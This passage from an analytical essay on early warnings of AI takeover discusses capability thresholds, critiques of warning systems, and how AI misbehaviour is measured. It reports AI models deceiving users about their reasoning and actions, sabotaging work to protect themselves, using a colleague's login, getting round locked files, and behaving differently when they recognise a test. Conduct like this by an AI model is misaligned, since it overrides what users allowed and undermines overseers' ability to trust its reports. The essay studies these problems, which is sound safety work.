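This makes it hard to set a threshold on the measure. The critics of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold suggest halting development when the horizon reaches two months, which works out to about 330 hours of full-time work. Sol was far below that threshold under one scoring method but may already have crossed it under another. The disagreement also comes from the model's behaviour, which a measure of ability was supposed to exclude.

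METR published a new version in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Clymer and colleagues projected in 2025 that agents might reach week-long software tasks by early 2027, so the trend has been fairly predictable. If that rate continued, the length would reach two months in about October 2027. We cannot estimate even a rough date like this from any of the warning levels.

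However, the trend is based mainly on tasks that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The title of METR's update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

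In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the headline trend is badly misleading. He says internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI systems handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

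Both sides could be right about different abilities. Developers have trouble training models to choose research directions well because those choices are hard to check. But it is easy to check whether a model has broken into a computer, and hacking is one of the abilities an AI system would most need to escape control. A model could therefore be a poor researcher and still cross the cyber threshold, as Astra did.

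### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Yet it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. These findings are compatible. If each stage of a project has to wait for the one before, and AI does 26% of the work instantly, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%.

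Newer readings are higher. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Several other estimates are available for the same company:

| Measure | Reading | Main weakness |
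|---|---|---|
| Share of research work that Claude leads | 26% | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times the earlier pace | The company's own estimate |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Leaves out newer, unreleased models |
| METR, using Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Covers tasks that are easy to check |
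| METR, overall | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
| Informal staff votes | Up to 12 times | Quick guesses about individual work |

METR's central estimate is at Anthropic's threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appears to have crossed it already, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That is a fair reading of the central estimate, but the range goes down to 1.3, well short of the threshold. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the present look faster than it is. A precise threshold is not much help when the measurement is this uncertain, unless the company has agreed to respond as soon as it can't rule out having crossed it.

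METR's figures suggest that the upward bend in misbehaviour Johnston predicts could come earlier at Anthropic than his model's starting value implies. His model starts with human work at five times AI work. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI, so human work would be roughly 1.5 times AI work. The same calculation gives a ratio of more than four with METR's low estimate of a 1.3-fold increase in pace. With its high estimate of a threefold increase, AI work at Anthropic would already exceed human work.

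### Perplexity as a shared threshold

The tests so far look for abilities that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a threshold that doesn't depend on guessing the right ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, he suggests limits that all developers would agree not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better.

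Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the developer takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities, with the sign reversed:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(next token)

A lower number means better prediction. Pachocki reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's internal code. If these figures use natural logarithms, they work out to typical probabilities of about 37% and 40% for the right token. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them.

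A developer can't set a limit on an ability it hasn't imagined, which is a serious problem for ordinary thresholds. Perplexity could at least indicate that new abilities are likely. Developers can also measure it early, before they have trained a model for particular kinds of work.

But perplexity would miss some large changes. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Companies also use different data, so their figures are not directly comparable, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a METR staff member who doubts that it is exactly the right basis for pacing development but thinks it is much better than computing power alone. The staff member's reason is that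 much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

### What ability leaves out

The main objection to all these thresholds is that they show when a takeover becomes possible, not whether one is under way. An exploit test can't distinguish a model that could break into a power grid but never would from an equally capable one that is waiting for an opportunity. If every leading model eventually crosses the threshold, the alarm stays on permanently and no longer distinguishes a safe path from a dangerous one.

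Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that ability is easier to measure than willingness to take over. Testers can see whether a model gets into a locked system, but they can't give it a real chance to take over to see whether it accepts. The dispute over Sol's time horizon shows that ability is not completely separate from behaviour, and a model that deliberately underperforms would invalidate the test. Still, an observed success is hard to dismiss, and the Astra tests produced several.

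The strength of this reply depends on what the threshold is for. If developers stop at the threshold, they never need to know what goals a more capable model would have had. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, partly supports this position. It argues for evolving limits on superintelligence even if it is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control.

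Companies have treated thresholds as checkpoints. Once a model passes one, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it is incapable, and must argue from its safeguards and inclinations instead. OpenAI faced this situation with Astra. It listed unauthorised action by the model as a danger alongside criminal misuse, and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It proposes that before a model crosses the first perplexity threshold, people must be able to monitor it well enough, which again requires them to detect misbehaviour.

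## The case against relying on any warning

Some critics think people shouldn't rely on warnings of AI takeover, even though better tests and more data could fix many of the weaknesses in forecasts, indicators and thresholds. They doubt that anyone would know what a warning meant, that people would act on it together, or that its numbers could justify expensive policies.

### Monitoring without a theory

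*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* argues that warning signs are useless to people who can't interpret them and have no way to fix the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote it as part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main example is OceanGate, a company that took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull.

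Critics told OceanGate that the hull would eventually fail. The company answered that its acoustic sensors and strain gauges would warn staff before that happened. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told senior managers that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds. He refused to authorise tests with people on board until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him.

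On 15 July 2022, passengers on OceanGate's submersible heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges then showed a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The next few deep dives went well. On 18 June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard, including the company's co-founder, Stockton Rush.

OceanGate's sensors had worked, but the company had no theory of carbon-fibre hulls with which to judge which readings were dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in the same position. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they don't know how its motives will change as it becomes more capable. Experimenters can sometimes get a model to try to kill its operators in a simulation, but nobody can tell how much it is planning and how much it is playing the part of a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and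 Soares also take little comfort in there being several safety plans, since alchemists in the year 1100 had several plans for turning lead into gold and none of them could have worked.

Even without a mature theory, OceanGate could have responded sensibly to the 2022 reading by following a rule that nobody dives after a permanent change in strain until inspectors have scanned the hull. Lochridge had asked for a scan more than four years earlier. Such a rule requires people to recognise an abnormal reading and to have a safe option, which for a submersible is staying at the surface. Both are harder with AI. Unlike a hull, a model might behave differently because someone is measuring it, and a company that stops developing AI may fall behind one that carries on.

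Johnston replies that he wants a warning system only to keep a good situation good. People would need separate reasons to believe that nearly all AI work was cooperative to begin with. As long as that remained true, uncooperative AI would be too weak to do much harm to the research that could expose it. An AI system that can sabotage only one piece of research in 50 would struggle to prevent a particular discovery, even if it chose the best piece to sabotage. Johnston does not promise that the warning system would work if things had already gone badly wrong. He also accepts that AI systems could defeat even this limited scheme by waiting for a rare chance to defect.

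This makes the monitors' job much easier because they only have to outdo weaker opponents. Johnston's model is also a rough attempt at the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares say is missing, because auditors could use it to work out which readings are dangerous and which repairs would help. The falling scores in Anthropic's audits suggest that developers can repair at least some of the misbehaviour they know about.

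But the reply depends heavily on starting with a sound hull. Strain gauges might help a crew keep it sound, but someone first has to establish that it is, and OceanGate never let Lochridge do that. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that anyone can yet establish the equivalent for AI. Under Johnston's most extreme assumptions, today's uncooperative share could be anywhere from 1% to 67%, so he can't show that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong.

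### The fire alarm argument

Even a warning that experts understood might not lead anyone to act. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

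Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so they stay calm while they check how others are reacting, and everyone mistakes everyone else's calm for a sign of safety. A fire alarm solves this by creating common knowledge, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but people can leave when it rings without looking foolish.

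He predicts that no event will do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, before AGI exists, mainly because people will always be able to dispute what a sign means. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI progress, but they also learned that a machine could play chess well without much general intelligence.

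Even the inventors of a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Most members of a panel of famous AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off when Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

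He also doubts that institutions that ignored earlier signs would respond well to a clearer one. His "law of continued failure" holds that an organisation competent enough to respond well to the next shock would probably have avoided the original mistake. He concludes that people can either act despite their uncertainty or wait until it is too late to help much. MIRI quoted this choice when announcing the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

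Later milestones fit his prediction fairly well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an online explainer, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tasks that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI systems have now managed all of them, and most people have not concluded that AGI is imminent. The explainer distinguishes these milestones from "warning shots", such as an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory. The distinction matters for a takeover warning because people could dismiss a chess victory as a trick and still take an attempted break-out seriously.

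### How people escape real fires

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that real fire alarms don't work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for instructions, then left quickly when a fire warden told them to. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals.

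Grace thinks people usually respond to danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, and a third goes to look. Each step makes the next one less embarrassing. On her quick reading of the history, the response to chemicals that damage the ozone layer developed in roughly this way, without any single event that convinced everyone at once. A few worried people investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences supported their hypothesis in 1976, and several countries introduced bans.

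She also points out that fire alarms depend on human decisions. Somebody decided how much smoke should set one off, and somebody else required people to leave the building when it sounds. A dean writes that rule for a university dormitory long before any fire, so he doesn't have to worry about looking frightened, and students who obey it can say they had no choice.

For AI, Grace suggests choosing measurable benchmarks in advance, getting authorities to agree on the precautions that should follow, and publishing how close the world is to each benchmark. This is close to a specification for an early warning system, and it doesn't require a sign that nobody can dispute. But it works only if the authorities keep to the plan. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause suggests how difficult that is, since an AI developer that pauses can lose ground to rivals that don't.

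Grace writes that the usual gradual escalation doesn't look obviously up to the challenge, and she suspects that people will agree to act on AI too late. She is also unsure that fear of embarrassment explains the original smoke experiment. Students who had stayed in the room said they thought the smoke was something harmless, such as steam or smog, and she thinks groups may sometimes judge risks better than nervous individuals do.

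### What the summer of 2026 showed

The response to the Hugging Face attack gives each of them some support. In *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026), a software engineer describes deciding to raise a personal alarm after considering it for more than three years. The reasons include that the engineer had been told at work to stop writing code, that a developer had partly withheld a leading model because of its dangerous capabilities, and that another model had broken out of its test environment and hacked a competent organisation. This is the kind of gradual build-up Grace describes, and she had recommended that people choose a personal trigger in advance.

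Company statements moved in the same direction, as OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and Amodei called for slower development. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an April 2025 article giving one researcher's view, predicted that by August 2027 AI agents would be trying to escape their data centres and lying to their operators, and that basically only alignment researchers would care. It was too pessimistic about the reaction, but it also expected social attitudes to shift gradually, which agrees with Grace.

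But people did not reach the kind of agreement that Yudkowsky says an alarm creates. Outside safety experts and OpenAI disagreed about whether OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level. The company released Astra within days of confirming that the model had reached that level.

Competition seems to be a bigger obstacle than embarrassment. Embarrassment seems to explain little of this, since the head of a leading AI company can now say in public that AI development is going too fast. A student who leaves a smoky room is safer even if everyone else stays, but a company that stops on its own may lose its lead without reducing the danger much. So even an alarm that everyone believed would have to come with some way of getting competitors to stop together.

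### Can anyone justify a probability of catastrophe?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, object to basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They consider three ways someone could try to justify such an estimate and think all three fail.

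**Induction** means estimating from past cases. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change their estimate by about 20%, which is an acceptable error for them. No past event is similar enough to extinction from AI to estimate its probability this way. Forecasters have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but they can't tell from these cases how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

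**Deduction** means calculating from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technology and government, and there is no comparable theory of either.

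Johnston's forecast, published two years later, is a deductive estimate in this sense, and the criticism applies to it because many of its inputs are guesses.

**Subjective estimates** rest on the forecaster's own judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held a tournament lasting several months in which participants estimated such risks and tried to persuade each other. Some were AI experts and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were far apart:

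| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The wording of a question can also change forecasts a lot. Yudkowsky cites a 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans within 121 years. Other researchers, asked about every task instead of every occupation, gave even odds within 44 years.

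A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerated estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other does the same but never reports less than 1%, and so could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

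If two forecasters both give every event its true probability, except that one never goes below 1%, their scores differ only on the roughly 1% of events whose true probability is under 1%, and only slightly on those. With ε as the 1% floor, the average gap is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Individual scores vary far more than that through luck. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead, judges would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts (1/ε⁴) under the logarithmic rule and a trillion (1/ε⁶) under the Brier score.

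Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of the risk are too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. In later work they call their approach resilience, meaning that society becomes better able to withstand and recover from harm.

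They still think people can usefully predict benchmark results or effects on jobs, because such events happen often enough for forecasters to build a track record, though they warn that a benchmark may reveal little about real work. Their argument therefore undermines a calculated chance of takeover much more than it undermines a list of incidents or a test of whether a model can break into a computer.

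### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to restrict AI, and the right choice depends on whether the risk is above some level. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, Aryeh Englander asked how, if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. He agreed that policies should suit a range of estimates, but thought they should also help if the risk turned out to be high.

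In his newsletter, AI industry critic Gary Marcus quoted a risk researcher who suggests starting with the decision and working out how high the risk would have to be to change it. If a policy would halve the chance of catastrophe at a cost equal to 1% of what a catastrophe would destroy, a simple cost-benefit comparison favors it when the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament would therefore support the policy, but the median superforecaster would not. By the same calculation, a cost of 0.1% would lower the threshold to 0.2%, and both would support it.

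Used like this, even poor estimates can help show which policies depend on the disagreement. Justifying a halt to development probably requires a precise estimate, but less disruptive measures, such as inspecting a company's monitoring, may not. The method becomes unhelpful if someone counts every life that might ever exist as part of the loss, since the downsides of almost any policy then look small by comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God.

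In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus defends probabilities because they make people accountable by letting others check who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to collect short-term forecasts, but it doesn't address the point about rare events.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked what such a probability assumes about how people will respond. Scientists can calculate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such clear baseline, because developers try to make their products controllable as a normal part of selling them. Johnston's model creates a baseline by assuming that companies don't change their safety effort, though some already have.

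### Would new evidence settle the disagreement?

After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it, in April and May 2023. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, while the worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put it at 20%. The institute published the results in 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) presented them in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

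The participants debated the risk and looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds. They estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their view of the risk if it did or didn't happen. Neither group moved far towards the other during the study. One of the most promising events for narrowing the disagreement was a finding by independent evaluators that AI had gained dangerous autonomous abilities. On average, the participants expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups, or 5%.

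The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information can't be the main cause of the two groups' disagreement, since extensive exposure to new evidence and opposing arguments had changed little. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a warning system will produce agreement. A formal finding of dangerous abilities is about the clearest result such a system could deliver, and both groups expected to keep disagreeing after it.

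However, the 5% is an average over the event happening and not happening. A finding that sceptics consider very unlikely adds little to that average, even if seeing it would change their minds a lot. Forecasters have also misjudged how soon such events might come. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups in the 2022 tournament had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved.

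Warnings may therefore arrive sooner than the sceptics expected, but the sceptics may still not find them persuasive. Someone can accept that AI is improving quickly and still think that people will keep it under control. Asking the same 22 people the same questions after the Hugging Face attack would test fairly directly how much a real incident changes their minds.

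## Can the true rate of AI misbehaviour be known?

The disagreement would be easier to narrow if people agreed on how often AI systems misbehave. The forecast, the warning levels and the case for any model that has crossed a capability threshold all depend on that rate. Companies publish the rate at which their monitors flag misbehaviour, which leaves out whatever the monitors miss and includes innocent behaviour they flag by mistake.

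### What the companies measure

OpenAI uses AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning and compare it with what the model tells the user. An answer counts as deceptive if it misrepresents that reasoning or what the model did. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time in large samples of real traffic from pre-release trials.

EleutherAI compares this with a rate of roughly 4.8% for the older o3. The decline between the two models was far from steady. GPT-5 was deceptive only slightly more often than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.1 Thinking, which came between them, was deceptive 7.7% of the time. Anyone who extrapolated from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Thinking would have concluded that deception was rising fast.

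OpenAI also ran tests that tempt a model to bluff, and the results moved in different directions:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts similar to ones that had produced deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Questions about a missing image, looser format | 34.1% | 54% |
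| Web searches with a broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

OpenAI has a fairly innocent explanation for some of the increases. When a prompt required a single number about a missing image, GPT-5.2 tended to follow the format and invent a number. Still, if users sent more prompts like that, the rate in real traffic would rise without any change in the model.

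The monitors also count a wide range of behaviour as deception, from lying about what a tool returned to sounding more confident than the model's reasoning justified. The 1.6% can therefore include behaviour that does nothing to help AI take over, such as overstating confidence in a film recommendation.

Google DeepMind's *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested Gemini models for sabotage, a behaviour more relevant to takeover, in 17 simulated coding and research settings. One AI model, the auditor, played the user and invented the files and tools, while the Gemini model did the work. Some scenarios gave the Gemini model a reason to protect itself or seek power. In others, sabotage would help it finish a legitimate task in a way the user didn't intend. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, but the rate tended to fall close to zero when the researchers made the settings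 more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the team's summary of this and a related study, shows that the measured rate depends heavily on the details of the test. The rate rose to as much as 8% when the auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour. In one scenario, a model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. The model committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs, but in only 0.2% after the researchers removed a sentence about wiping its weights.

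The researchers attribute much of the sabotage to excessive zeal in pursuing a goal and to role-play, since Gemini tends to play along with scenarios it thinks are fictional. This suggests that 2–3% is too high an estimate for real work. But in a reply to readers, the team argued that a model whose behaviour depends on particular phrases is effectively misaligned, because people will never keep every such phrase out of its work. Both spreadsheet figures are right for their own setting. Which matters more depends on how often real work contains a sentence like that one, and that can't be measured in a simulation.

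The related study used real alignment research code from inside Google to give models natural chances to weaken safeguards, for instance while reviewing changes to a system that monitors models like themselves. Gemini models schemed only when the testers had added prompts that gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* likewise found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models. The rate of deliberate sabotage in this kind of work is therefore probably well below 2%, at least when the opportunities look like those in the tests.

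### A rate for which situations?

A model has no single rate of misbehaviour, any more than a driver has a single rate of accidents for all roads and weather. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 coding sessions from a public collection of real work and cut each one off partway. An auditor model then continued the session as the user and steered it towards one of three temptations. With three models, this made 900 audits:

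| Situation | What counted as overreach | Share of sessions, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
| The user only asks questions | Changing files | 6–31% |
| The agent needs to edit a locked file | Trying to get round the lock | 87–94% |

The rate of misbehaviour depended far more on the situation than on the model. Each of the three models was the worst in one of the three situations, so nobody could say which model misbehaves most overall without deciding how common each situation is.

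This may not all be misbehaviour, since an agent could reasonably take a locked file for a technical fault. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against changing locked files, two of the models stopped changing them completely, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions out of 100. That 13% is much better evidence of a problem than the original 87–94%. Even so, most of this behaviour is overeagerness to help the user, and there is little reason to think it would spread to the next generation of AI in the way Johnston's definition of uncooperative work requires.

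The forecast needs a rate for AI development, and as Lim and Neo point out, outsiders can't use the companies' records of that work.

The measuring instrument matters too. Many of these audits use or adapt Petri, in which one AI model constructs a scenario, a second acts in it and a third grades the result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how far its scores depend on the setup. They looked at reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to finish an impossible coding task, and scored it from 1 to 10. The model under test in each row below is Grok 4.5:

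| Auditor | Extra material for the auditor | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Records of Grok's behaviour on a related benchmark | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | None | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | A real codebase to draw on | 1.3 |

When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the benchmark's abstract, most of the rise seen with the benchmark records remained, so the auditor had probably picked up ideas for scenarios from the records but learned little about Grok. The records had no effect when the researchers described reward hacking differently. For two other behaviours, neither kind of material had a consistent effect.

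This is mainly a problem for Petri when someone reads its score as a frequency. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced it as a tool for exploring many scenarios, and it drew out deception and attempts to undermine oversight across 14 models. Such a search is good at showing what a model can be led to do. Anthropic similarly describes its own summer 2026 findings as what turned up when researchers actively looked for serious failures.

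### When the model recognises the test

A realistic scenario can still give the wrong rate if the model identifies it as a test. In one training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied in 2025, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests and often identified their exact purpose.

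Researchers usually count how often a model mentions suspecting that it is being tested, which probably underestimates how often it suspects this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models. For each model, a simple classifier trained on that activity could identify the test prompt in a random pair of one test prompt and one real prompt more than 70% of the time. The classifiers were well short of reliable, but their results show that a model can carry information about the difference without mentioning it.

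The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a more direct method, showing a model one test transcript and one real transcript and asking which is which. This method detects much more test awareness. The Gemini researchers replied that it gives an upper limit, because a test is easier to spot when the model knows that one of the two transcripts must be a test. The real figure presumably lies between the two methods' estimates.

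If a model recognised 20.6% of its tests and behaved perfectly in all of those, an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5% would mean a true rate of about 3.1%, which is a tolerable error. If it recognised 90% of them, the same observed rate would mean a true rate of 25%. The error could also be much larger than the average recognition rate suggests if a model mainly recognises the tests with the strongest temptations, which are often the most contrived. Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. It usually did for Gemini, but sometimes the model decided that the test was checking whether it could deceive, and so it tried to deceive.

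Lim and Neo's method helps here because most of what the model sees comes from a real session. In the 900 audits, no model said it was in a test, and five were unsure. One was unsure in 100 real sessions. A judge model compared transcripts with genuine ones and picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, against 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios Petri built from scratch. These results are encouraging, but the comparison used only ten of the sessions, and a model may notice that it didn't write the earlier part of the conversation.

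Monitoring real work avoids the problem of staged tests, but it depends on what the monitors can read. Comparisons between generations are less reliable when a new model is harder to monitor than the last, as OpenAI found with Astra in September 2026. EleutherAI estimates that OpenAI's deception monitors catch about 84% of the cases they should, a measure called recall. If that figure is right, counting the missed cases would raise GPT-5.2's rate only from 1.6% to about 1.9% (1.6 ÷ 0.84). But testers can calculate recall only from cases that somebody has already identified, so the figure leaves out deception that neither people nor monitors recognise.

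### Auditing old models with new tools

Johnston's main proposal for finding the true rate is the retrospective audit, which means keeping an old model unchanged and retesting it with each new generation of audit tools. The auditors keep improving, but the old model can't learn to hide anything new.

Observability then depends on two dates, the model's date t and the audit's date t′:

O(t, t′) = m(t′) / (m(t′) + e(t))

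Here m is the stock of monitoring at the time of the audit, and e is the stock of evasion when the model appeared. Filling in the results for several models and several audits gives a table. In this invented example, the true rate is always 5%, and both monitoring and evasion double every five months (arithmetic):

| Model | January audit | June audit | November audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January model | 2.5% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
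| June model | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| November model | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

If a company keeps using its January audit, it will see the measured rate of misbehaviour fall from 2.5% to 1.0% in ten months. If it tests each model with the newest audit available at the time, it will see no change. If it retests the January model with newer audits, it will see the rate rise. All three trends can occur even if the models are behaving no better or worse than before.

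Johnston infers the fix rate from a decline in the misbehaviour found by an unchanged audit. The decline alone can't show how much comes from repairs and how much from misbehaviour taking new forms that the audit doesn't cover.

The top row is the useful one for finding the true rate. Suppose auditors have preserved 10,000 tasks that a model carried out, and they re-examine them every five months. The table follows two such models (arithmetic):

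| Audit | Cases found, model A | Cases found, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 333 | 333 |
| 3 | 400 | 429 |
| 4 | 444 | 529 |
| 5 | 471 | 628 |
| 6 | 485 | 717 |

For model A, each audit after the second adds fewer cases than the one before, and the total is levelling off towards 500. Its true rate is therefore about 5%, and the first audit missed half of the misbehaviour. For model B, the sixth audit still adds 89 cases. Its true rate is 10%, and the first audit caught a quarter of the misbehaviour.

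The first two audits gave identical results for both models, but monitoring doubled between audits for model A and grew by only half for model B. Nobody would know this at the time, so extrapolating from two readings could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Auditors have to wait for the curve to flatten, which takes well over a year in this example even though auditing improves quickly.

A flat curve is not enough by itself, since the curve would also flatten if auditing research had stalled. Johnston therefore adds the condition that the latest audits must still be finding misbehaviour in new models that older audits would have missed. If they are, but they find nothing more in the old model, there is probably little left to find there. He concedes that a determined adversary could try to control what auditors discover so that both conditions appear to be met, though he thinks this would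 be hard to keep up. The curve might also flatten too slowly to be useful.

The tasks have to be ones the old model did, or at least a fair sample of them, so someone has to preserve the working environment along with the model. This is harder for agents that search the web, because the web changes.

### What Anthropic's system cards show

Some evidence supports the rising row. Older models tend to score worse on the newer audits in Anthropic's system cards than they did on earlier ones, and since the models hadn't changed, the difference must come from the audits.

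It is less clear what changed in the audits. Petri went from version 2.0 to 3.0 over this period, and Anthropic used different judge models for each card. A stricter judge would give the same behaviour a higher score. Because the scores are ratings, not rates, a rise could also mean that misbehaviour became more serious rather than more frequent. Two AI systems read the values off bar charts, which added an error of 0.1 to 0.2 points, but their readings agreed closely, so this is a minor problem.

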